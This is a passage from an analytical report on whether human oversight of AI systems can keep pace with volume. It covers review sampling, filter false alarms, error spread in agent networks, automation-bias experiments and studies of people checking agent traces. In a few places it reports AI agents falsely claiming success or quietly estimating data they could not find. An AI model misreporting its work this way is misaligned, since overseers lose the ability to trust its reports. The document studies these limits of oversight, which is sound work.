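Slowing the agents is the direct remedy. If each agent sends one message an hour, traffic falls to 24 million messages a day, and 20,000 readers can keep up. A team of 1,000 could keep up only if each agent sent one message every 20 hours, which would probably make the agents too slow to be worth buying. It makes more sense to hold only messages with serious consequences for review, without slowing the agents. If one message in 1,000 asks for something irreversible, such as deleting a database, 1,200 readers could read all of those requests before they were carried out. Someone would first have to identify those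 messages correctly, and the readers would have to be able to judge them as fast as they read them.

Hiring more reviewers works badly against steady growth. In Naito's model, doubling their number postpones the overload by only 2.6 years if the load grows by 30 per cent a year, and by almost five years if it grows by 15 per cent. Naito therefore prefers to limit what enters the queue, for example with a cap based on countable features like length. The model is uncalibrated, and its pessimistic result depends on the assumption that reviewers' productivity rises only at a modest, roughly linear rate. If better tools also raised review capacity by 30 per cent a year, it would keep up with the load and the overload would never come. Sudden jumps are harder to plan for. Naito reports that applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's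 figure, a jump the trade press linked to AI-assisted drafting.

Software teams already have this problem. In OpenAI's *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues write that autonomous systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. In *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), Romanchuk and Bondar expect reviewers to keep signing off changes, but to rely on passing automated tests instead of reading the code. The record of such an approval looks the same as the record of a careful one. They argue that adding more automated tests makes this worse, because reviewers then have more test results to look at and no more time.

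Romanchuk and Bondar offer an argument but no measurements, and they assume that real review stops abruptly at some threshold instead of getting gradually worse. But they sensibly suggest making people responsible for batches of decisions, or for a whole system, where nobody can understand each decision. A person responsible for a batch can read a sample of it, which isn't an option for someone who must sign every item.

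### Reading a sample

To find out whether the traffic contains faults, nobody has to read most of it. Suppose a share p of the messages is faulty and reviewers pick messages at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of being sound, so the probability that n picks are all sound is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one fault, this must fall to 0.05, which gives:

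n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, this is about 3/p. With one fault in 10,000, reviewers need about 30,000 messages, or 25 reader-days of work.

The formula does not include the amount of traffic. Plant inspectors use the same mathematics to check shipments for pests. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard under the International Plant Protection Convention, lists the sample sizes needed to detect pests with 95 per cent confidence when 1 per cent of a shipment is infested. An inspector needs 258 units from a shipment of 1,000, 294 from 10,000, and 298 from 200,000 or more.

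A law requiring people to review 5 per cent of all messages would therefore be a poor way to detect faults. The million-agent network would need 60,000 readers a day. A small firm with 1,000 messages a day would read 50, and if one in 100 messages were faulty, it would have only about a 40 per cent chance of finding a faulty one.

Finding no faults in a sample does not mean the rest of the traffic has none. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that if none of n patients has suffered a complication, the risk could still be as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. By the same rule, if 30,000 randomly chosen messages are all sound, up to 1 in 10,000 messages on the network could still be faulty, or 144,000 a day.

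Small samples establish very little about how often an agent fails. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports repeated runs of AI agents on business tasks such as correcting a contract price. Where an agent did no damage in eight runs, the true damage rate could still be as high as 37 per cent. On another task, agents did damage in 4 of 32 runs. At that rate, a set of eight runs would show no damage about a third of the time. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) similarly criticises AI developers' safety reports, because a failure rate of 0 per cent is hard to interpret without the number of trials and the rule for choosing them.

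Measuring an error rate takes more reading than finding one error. To estimate a rate of one in 10,000 to within half its value either way, reviewers must read roughly 154,000 messages, which takes 128 reader-days, again regardless of the traffic volume. A large organisation could do that every month. People can therefore still estimate how often a system errs at enormous volumes, provided they can recognise a faulty message when they read one. However, sampling does almost nothing to stop harm. A sample of 30,000 would contain about three of that day's 144,000 faulty messages, and the rest would take effect unseen.

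### Where sampling breaks down

The figure of 25 reader-days depends on several favourable assumptions. The table changes them one at a time.

| Situation | Messages to read | Reader-days |
|---|---|---|
| One message in 10,000 is faulty, and reviewers recognise every fault | 30,000 | 25 |
| Reviewers recognise one fault in ten | 300,000 | 250 |
| Faults show only in whole cases of 50 messages, and one case in 10,000 is faulty | 1.5 million | 1,250 |
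| The overseer wants the same assurance about each of 1,000 companies | 30 million | 25,000 |
| One message in 10 million is faulty | 30 million | 25,000 |

The most obvious difficulty is finding rare faults. If one message in 10 million is faulty, there are still 144 faulty messages a day, and any of them could be an order to delete a database. Reassuring calculations often assume that faults are common. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing whether people at AI companies understand the work they are responsible for. It calculates that 17 random audits a quarter have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if 25 per cent of the audited contributions fail. If only 1 per cent fail, the chance falls to 16 per cent.

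A sample that looks large enough can still miss faults that are clustered. Suppose all 144,000 faulty messages come from 100 broken agents. Reviewers who pick 30,000 single messages at random from the whole day will do as well as before. Reading the complete logs of 21 agents is easier and covers about the same amount of text, but the chance of including a broken agent is only 0.2 per cent. Similarly, reviewers who sample only during office hours will miss a fault that occurs at three in the morning.

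The IPPC recommends dividing a shipment into parts and sampling from each, which usually makes detection more accurate. An overseer who wants one answer about the whole can review a small sample, but the number of items to review rises quickly if she wants a separate answer about every company, region or group of customers. This makes it harder to reveal patterns across many decisions, because a bias against a small group may hardly affect the overall error rate.

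Some faults can't be seen in any single message. In the credit card example, the salary was misread even though each message looked fine by itself. A sample of 30,000 messages covers one in 48,000, so the chance that it contains both messages from a particular pair is about one in 2.3 billion. To find these faults, reviewers have to sample whole cases. The IPPC gives similar advice about pests that move around, for which it may be better to inspect cartons than single plants. Sampling whole cases multiplies the amount reviewers have to read, and when several firms share a case, it also requires joined logs, as incident investigations do.

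Reviewers also miss some of the faults they read. If they recognise only a share φ of them, the formula becomes n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − φp). In IPPC's tables, inspectors who miss half the infested units must double their sample, from 2,995 to 5,990 for an infestation of one in 1,000. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* to decide how many records of AI agents' test runs to examine. Reviewers who find no fault in 59 records can rule out a fault rate of 5 per cent, but they need 119 records if they miss half the faults.

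Both calculations treat misses as random, which is reasonable for a tired reader who occasionally overlooks a wrong number. The assumption fails if nobody on the team understands a certain kind of fault, because φ is then zero and no sample is large enough for reviewers to catch it.

### Filtering the traffic first

Software can read everything and pass the suspicious messages to people. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of bad messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones, with one message in 10,000 bad. This is what it does in a day:

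| | Bad messages | Good messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 129,600 | 14,398,560 | 14,528,160 |
| Not flagged | 14,400 | 1,425,457,440 | 1,425,471,840 |

The filter produces about 14.5 million flags, with 111 false alarms for every correct one. Reading them all would still take 12,100 people, down from 1.2 million without the filter. The filter also misses 14,400 bad messages, which no reviewer will read.

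People tend to overlook this because they judge a filter by its accuracy and forget how rare the bad messages are. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every break-in could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring the alarms.

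A similar confusion has affected policy. Computer Weekly's *Proposals for scanning encrypted messages should be cut from Online Safety Bill* reports that two researchers, Anderson and Gilbert, criticised European Commission estimates for software to detect child grooming. The Commission estimated that a 10 per cent false alarm rate and a million grooming messages would give 100,000 false alarms. The researchers objected that Europeans send 10 billion text messages a day, and that 10 per cent of those is a billion. The Commission's figure would be about right if "10 per cent" meant the share of alarms that are false, while the researchers' figure is right if it means the share of innocent messages that the software flags. Anyone buying a filter should ask which rate the seller means.

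In the hypothetical network, reducing false alarms helps far more than catching more bad messages. Even if the filter caught every bad message, only 1 per cent of its flags would be correct. If it instead wrongly flagged only one good message in 11,000, half its flags would be correct and 216 people could read them all.

Two filters in a row could get close to that. If a second filter with the same accuracy checked everything the first had flagged, about 260,000 flags would remain, and 45 per cent of them would be correct. This works only if the filters make unrelated mistakes. If the second repeated half of the first one's false alarms, more than seven million flags would remain. Requiring both filters to agree can also miss real faults. Mohl and colleagues combined two AI scanners for broken tools by using a cautious average of their scores. False alarms fell to 3 per cent of sound records,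 but the combination caught only a tenth of the real failures, while the better scanner alone had caught about three quarters.

Good results on common faults do not carry over to rare ones. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a simple detector ranked agents' runs by how likely the agent was to have falsely reported success. Reviewers who read the top 10 per cent would find 72 per cent of the false reports, and half the runs they read would contain one. This is useful, but the figures imply that about 7 per cent of all the runs contained false reports. If only one run in 10,000 did, a detector with the same accuracy would be right about once in every 750 runs it flagged.

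Filters with many false alarms make it harder to stop harmful actions, because real alarms are in the same review queue as false ones. They can also hide patterns. If the number of bad messages in the network doubled overnight, the daily count of flags would rise by less than 1 per cent. An increase in the false alarm rate from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent would raise the count by a similar amount.

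A filter also can't replace a random sample. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests either sampling at random or deliberately choosing odd cases, such as runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps. Reviewing odd cases is a good way to find problems, but as IPPC points out about targeted inspections, it doesn't show how common those problems are.

### Errors that spread in seconds

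Even with unlimited staff, an error can spread faster than a person can read it. Suppose an agent receives an error and passes it to two new agents one second later, and each of them does the same. The number of new recipients doubles every second, so the error reaches a million agents in about 20 seconds. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs 24 seconds to read one of these messages.

Agents would probably not choose their recipients so neatly. *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023) analyses a network in which everyone who has heard a rumour contacts R random others in each round, including some who already know it. Reaching all n members takes about log₁₊ᴿ(n) + ln(n)/R rounds on average, give or take a constant. With a million agents each making two contacts a second, the two terms add up to 19.5 seconds (12.6 plus 6.9). The first term is roughly the period of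 rapid growth, and the second is roughly the time needed to reach the last few agents.

The number of agents makes little difference, and even a billion would take about 29 seconds. The sending rate matters much more. If each agent contacts one random other agent a minute, as in the original network, the same formula gives about 34 minutes, which is long enough for an alert person to press a stop button. Slowing the agents therefore helps even if people read no more messages than before.

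Adding reviewers does very little to catch a spreading error sooner. Suppose the number of copies of the error doubles every second and reviewers read one message in 1,200. On average, the agents will have sent about 1,200 copies before a reviewer picks one up, roughly ten seconds after the first. Ten times as many reviewers would pick one up only about three seconds sooner, and would still have to read it.

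Mitchell and colleagues make a common argument that people must assess what agents do in real time, because people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs and tests before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions. This is persuasive for an agent that works for an hour on one task. When an error spreads within seconds, real-time assessment is still necessary, but no human can do it, so any protection has to be in place before the error occurs. Investigations and explanations are less affected because they can wait. An investigator with complete logs can take weeks to trace the million copies back to the first one, and a customer can still get an explanation of what went wrong.

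The calculation also assumes that every recipient accepts the error and passes it on. If fewer than half did, each agent that accepted the error would spread it to fewer than one other on average, and it would die out. A simple automatic check that made agents reject a bad figure more than half the time would therefore contain this kind of error better than a million readers could.

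## Experiments and field studies of people checking automated decisions

The sample sizes in the last section depend on how many faults reviewers recognise when they see them. Researchers have measured this for people who check one recommendation at a time, usually by deliberately making some recommendations wrong. In experiments that also include people working without the machine, those people usually do better than the checkers on the cases the machine gets wrong.

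### Automation bias in breast screening

Automation bias can lead a person to follow a machine's wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Aviation researchers described the tendency first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Even diligent people can develop it, because checking takes time and someone who has seen a system give ten right answers has some reason to trust the eleventh.

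*Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in 2023, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists sorted 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category suggested by what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

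| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, with effect sizes (r) between 0.93 and 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. But they compare readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have read the same 12 mammograms unaided. The AI was also simulated, with an error rate of 30 per cent, which few hospitals would tolerate for long.

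*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared mammogram reading with and without a commercial AI product. Ten readers from England's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and then again with AI six weeks later. The median share of AI-missed cancers that readers caught fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often with AI, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. This small change probably does not explain the whole drop in detection.

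The same readers did better where the AI raised a false alarm. They correctly cleared 39 per cent of those healthy cases with AI and 21 per cent without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area without AI, but two did so with it. Readers can examine and dismiss a prompt on the screen, but they get no prompt when the AI misses a cancer.

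Experience may matter more for false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. False AI findings cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63 to 23 per cent, while very experienced readers did not change their ratings. Both studies are small, but together they suggest that long practice helps people reject false alarms more than it helps them notice what the AI has missed.

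To estimate an error rate by sampling decisions, reviewers who recognise 39 per cent of faults need a sample almost twice as large as reviewers who recognise 71 per cent. An auditor should therefore judge each case before seeing the system's answer. This adds no work if she was going to read the whole case anyway.

Real screening programmes have nevertheless done well with AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial, AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without AI, and had the same rate of false positives and 44 per cent less reading work. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it.

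The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose the AI flags 90 of 100 cancers. By Taib and colleagues' figures, readers would overlook about three more of the ten it misses than they would unaided. They would more than make up for this if the prompts helped them find four more of the other 90. The programme would then save lives on balance, even though a few women would have been better off with an unaided reader.

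### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Many researchers expected that overseers would spot bad recommendations more easily if they could see the reasons for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this with a very simple model that estimates apartment prices by adding up an amount for each feature. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated prices, most of them with the model's help. Those who had its help saw a version with either two or eight features, and saw either the amounts or only the resulting price.

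People who saw the amounts the two-feature model used were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed it no more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. People who could see that figure corrected the price less than people who could not.

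A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices had the same result. The effect was small in both. Judging by the published test statistics, showing the model's workings accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers on that apartment in the first experiment and nearly 3 per cent in the second. The problem seems to have been too much information. In a later experiment, a note pointing out the apartment's odd layout made the difference essentially disappear. For an overseer in a welfare office, an alert that two income records conflict may similarly be more useful than a full account of the scoring model.

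Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in earlier studies that found explanations helpful, the AI was so much more accurate than the people that they would have done best by always following its answer. They instead chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, and recruited 1,626 users. On one task, judging whether beer reviews were positive, the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

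These experiments used models that are now very old. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested the same question with language models and got mixed results. When 27 people solved visual puzzles, their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the AI's answer. After they also saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 49 per cent. This is close to what Bansal and colleagues found.

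However, explanations helped a great deal on logic questions from the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups and picked questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Share of the AI's errors they corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 36.2% |
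| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 47.5% |

With ChatGPT-5's explanations, people did better than the AI alone. The advantage was large, though the exact effect sizes are uncertain because each group had only 20 people. The expert explanations came from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who had cut them to two sentences at most. The disappointing result for these explanations may therefore partly reflect how little they contained. Even in the best group, people let more than half of the AI's errors through.

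*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) offers one explanation for this. It argues that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and check an explanation if doing so is less work than solving the problem themselves. They can compare a written argument with the question line by line, but a description of a visual pattern is hard to verify without solving the puzzle again. By the same reasoning, a credit officer can quickly compare "income: 3,400 a year" with a payslip, but has little way to check a list of forty weights.

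An easily read explanation can still be hard to check. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. When wrong recommendations came with simple, limited explanations, their choices were less accurate.

Another option is to warn people about the system itself. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 non-experts decide parole cases alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Decisions made with the chart were fairer than unaided ones, but only marginally fairer than those made with AI advice alone. Because the bias figures were randomly generated, the experiment shows that people respond to such a warning, but not whether they can make good use of an accurate one.

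### Making people think first

Delaying advice may stop people from accepting it too readily. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals. Some people saw each suggestion and its explanation immediately, while others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

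When the AI was wrong about a meal, people who saw its advice at once picked its wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who had a delay or an extra step. This is a modest effect (Cohen's d of 0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation). The delay or extra step also raised how often people found the right ingredient in these cases from 8 to 27 per cent, but people with no AI found it 49 per cent of the time. Across all meals, making people think first did not raise accuracy. Both groups with AI did equally well, and better than people without it.

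Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports a study of 373 participants in which three interventions of this kind failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. They failed particularly with people who don't much enjoy hard thinking. Some clinicians still favour the approach. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's, and calls this the cheapest protection available.

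A pause adds little time for a radiologist who has to study the image anyway. In an office that handles 20,000 automated decisions a day, a 30-second pause on each would take up the working day of 21 people, not counting the time spent checking.

### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences using Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the standard deviation. People working with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but somewhat worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

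The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people did, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task also know when to distrust advice about it.

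The kind of task mattered too. The performance of human-AI combinations fell when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), which is what most overseers do. It seemed to improve when people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference on average.

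The individual results varied widely, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular office. The experiments also predate today's models. As AI gets better at more tasks, human checkers will improve accuracy on fewer of them. There may still be reason to have a checker, since a refused applicant may want a person to hear his side even if the software is right more often. But an organisation that justifies oversight on grounds of accuracy should first find out how well its staff do the task without the machine.

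In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task beforehand, giving some parts to the AI and the others to people. Their average result was promising (g = 0.22), but three experiments are far too few to establish a benefit.

### What happens in public agencies and banks

Professionals do not always defer to software. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's research centre, asked 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany to make lending and hiring decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to be fair, and others from a biased one. The centre's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that these overseers largely ignored the advice. They were as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one, though the fair AI reduced gender bias somewhat (EU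 Policy Lab, 2025). EDPS adds that staff tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Their habits and loyalties seem to have mattered more here than automation bias, and a better explanation of the software would not change those.

The best-known British case is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham police introduced in 2017. It rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high, but officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation. According to the EDPS, officers frequently followed the tool, and observers thought its scores guided decisions about whom to charge and whom to release onto the Checkpoint rehabilitation programme. This suggests the tool influenced officers, but it is impossible to say whether they relied on it too much without a count of how often they disagreed with it and how often they were right to.

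Spain has such a count for VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. EDPS reports that an external audit found police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. This sounds like rubber-stamping, and it may be, but the figure alone can't establish that. Suppose a system makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and consider three overseers:

| Overseer | Override rate | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Errors left |
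|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides exactly the wrong decisions | 5% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 500 decisions at random | 5% | 25 | 475 | 950 |
| Never overrides | 0% | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The first two overseers have the same override rate, but one removes every error and the other nearly doubles the number of errors. An overseer who does nothing is better than the one who picks at random. A useful measure needs to include both the share of wrong decisions that overseers correct and the share of right decisions that they reverse.

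Calculating either number requires knowing the right answer, which is often hard in public administration. If police protect a woman whom VioGén rates as high-risk and no attack follows, the rating may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

A low override rate can also result from pressure from management. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but EDPS describes heavy workloads, poor guidance and some local managers who discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which demanded repayments from welfare recipients based on automated data matching, many staff processed debt notices without proper review because management rewarded volume, and a clearer interface would not have helped them or the Polish advisers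 do much better.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what they require. He argued that the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and get public approval.

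"Unable" is a little strong. People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations corrected almost half of the errors on the logic questions, though people who saw the advice immediately corrected only 8 per cent of the AI's errors about meals. Correcting even a modest share of errors may be worthwhile where each one is serious. But Green is surely right about the burden of proof, and an agency that relies on its staff to catch mistakes should know how many they catch.

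### Twelve assumptions and what to do about them

In its 2025 paper, EDPS lists twelve assumptions that organisations and lawmakers make too easily, each with an example of how it failed.

| Assumption | Example against it |
|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on autopilot did not detect a white truck against a bright sky |
| It will pass unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
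| Automation does not affect human judgement | Radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Durham officers often followed HART |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | Ofqual's advisers could not change how it used its grading algorithm |
| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down |
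| Overseers have working means to override | Polish advisers had little time and unclear guidance |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose worse treatments after wrong but simply explained advice |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many oncologists lacked the time or tools to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked training in reading risk scores |
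| Overseers are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television when her car killed a pedestrian |
| Overseers have the right intentions | Robodebt staff worked to volume targets |

EDPS chose these cases to illustrate its points, so they don't show how often oversight fails. The causes of failure differ widely across the cases, so better information would prevent only some of the failures.

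Some of the remedies require about the same resources however many decisions are made. EDPS wants organisations to train overseers on real examples of the system's failures, protect them from reprisals when they override it, and design screens that encourage critical thinking. Outside auditors should examine how much staff depend on the system. Overseers could serve limited terms so that they do not grow too close to the organisation, and affected people should be able to go to court. EDPS also recommends explanations and confidence scores, despite its own warning about explanations. The experiments only partially support this, since probabilities did not significantly improve accuracy in either of the tasks Cohen and colleagues tested.

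Other remedies take staff time on every decision. Overseers need enough time to review each case, and for critical decisions EDPS suggests adding a second person. This works well only if the two people make unrelated mistakes, so the second should judge the case without knowing the first person's view or, ideally, the machine's.

Checking a machine may make people more sceptical than checking a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one. But final accuracy was lower with AI as the first reader (80.8 per cent) than with a human (85.0 per cent), because the AI raised more false alarms.

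The most useful idea on the list comes from X-ray screening. Software inserts fake threats into the images at unpredictable moments, then tells the operator whether she caught them. This keeps people alert when real threats are rare. It also measures the share of known errors that the overseer catches, which cannot be learned from an override rate.

### From a fifteen-minute task to a working day

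Laboratory experiments are good at isolating causes. Everyone in the apartment experiments saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference between the groups must have come from how the model appeared on the screen. Such experiments are a sound way to choose between two designs, but they are much less reliable for predicting how many errors a particular office will miss.

The machine in these tasks is wrong on 25 per cent of the meals, 30 per cent of the later mammograms and 40 per cent of the logic questions, far more often than a working system should be. People tend to become less vigilant when failures are rare, so they could be worse at catching errors in daily work than in the laboratory. But a credit officer who has used the same software for three years may know its weak points and can telephone the applicant, which no one in these experiments could do.

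The participants also differ from real overseers. Many were online workers who spent about 15 minutes on a task with little at stake. Expertise helps, but only modestly. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested people on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's label was wrong, experienced tutors were also wrong in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 75.5 per cent for lay people.

None of these experiments had people work through a growing queue for eight hours, the condition that matters most at high volume. Nor did they involve an AI agent that repeatedly asks for approval during one task. Early results can fail to carry over to wider use. According to Pesapane, American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of software for detecting breast cancer, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the expected benefit. An agency would learn more by testing its own staff with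 planted errors, on the busiest days as well as the quiet ones.

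## Studies of people approving and supervising AI agents

Overseeing an AI agent involves much more checking than reviewing a single recommendation. The agent may take fifty steps to answer one question and ask for permission at several of them. Researchers have studied how people check a finished result using the agent's trace and how they approve actions while the agent runs. Most participants were software developers or other employees of technology companies, who should be better at these tasks than the average user.

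### Checking finished work from a trace

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find an agent's errors. They ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system with an agent that browses the web, runs code and handles files. The system's full trace shows the plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

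In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and had the full trace for each. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result. The hardest task was calculating how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts failed. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. In another task, the trace listed three items in a pizza order, but the basket held two, and the participant believed the trace. Another participant saw that the agent had not used the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

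The participants could see every step, but they found the text long and repetitive. Several looked only at the final answer, or went further only if something in it seemed odd. These checks can miss an estimated ticket price because it doesn't look odd.

The second study tested three shorter summaries, with the full trace still available. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct.

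| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers detected | Correct answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | A short text justifying the answer, with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | What a correct answer must satisfy, and what the agent assumed | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

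The detection rates correspond to 9, 12 and 15 wrong answers out of 23. Each summary also had its own set of tasks, so easier questions may explain some of the difference.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But these agents went wrong in carrying out sensible steps. Opening the aquarium's website, finding the prices and comparing them is the right process, and it looks the same whether or not the agent found the youth price. A flowchart shows the steps but not how well the agent carried them out. A specification directs the reader to the result, such as whether the answer uses the real price for a five-year-old. Screenshots could also give false comfort, because they showed the evidence the agent had used but not the pages it had never opened.

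With the specification, some participants lost track of how the agent had reached its answer and went back to the full trace. For the third study, the researchers therefore built an interface that marks each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted and links it to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half the results were wrong.

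When people found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. That is a medium-sized effect (Hedges' g of −0.65), though its 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero. Overall accuracy hardly changed, rising from 73 to 77 per cent, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that both extra correct judgements came from rejecting fewer correct answers.

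People did become more confident in their judgements when they missed an error, with confidence rising from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). The green ticks beside the requirements may be part of the reason. The researchers placed them by hand according to the agent's own account in the trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported it as met.

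These figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants. The conditions were also generous, since participants had about five minutes per result and could use a search engine to do the task themselves. At the pace they worked, an overseer could check about 130 results in an eight-hour day and would miss nearly half of the wrong ones.

### Approving actions one at a time

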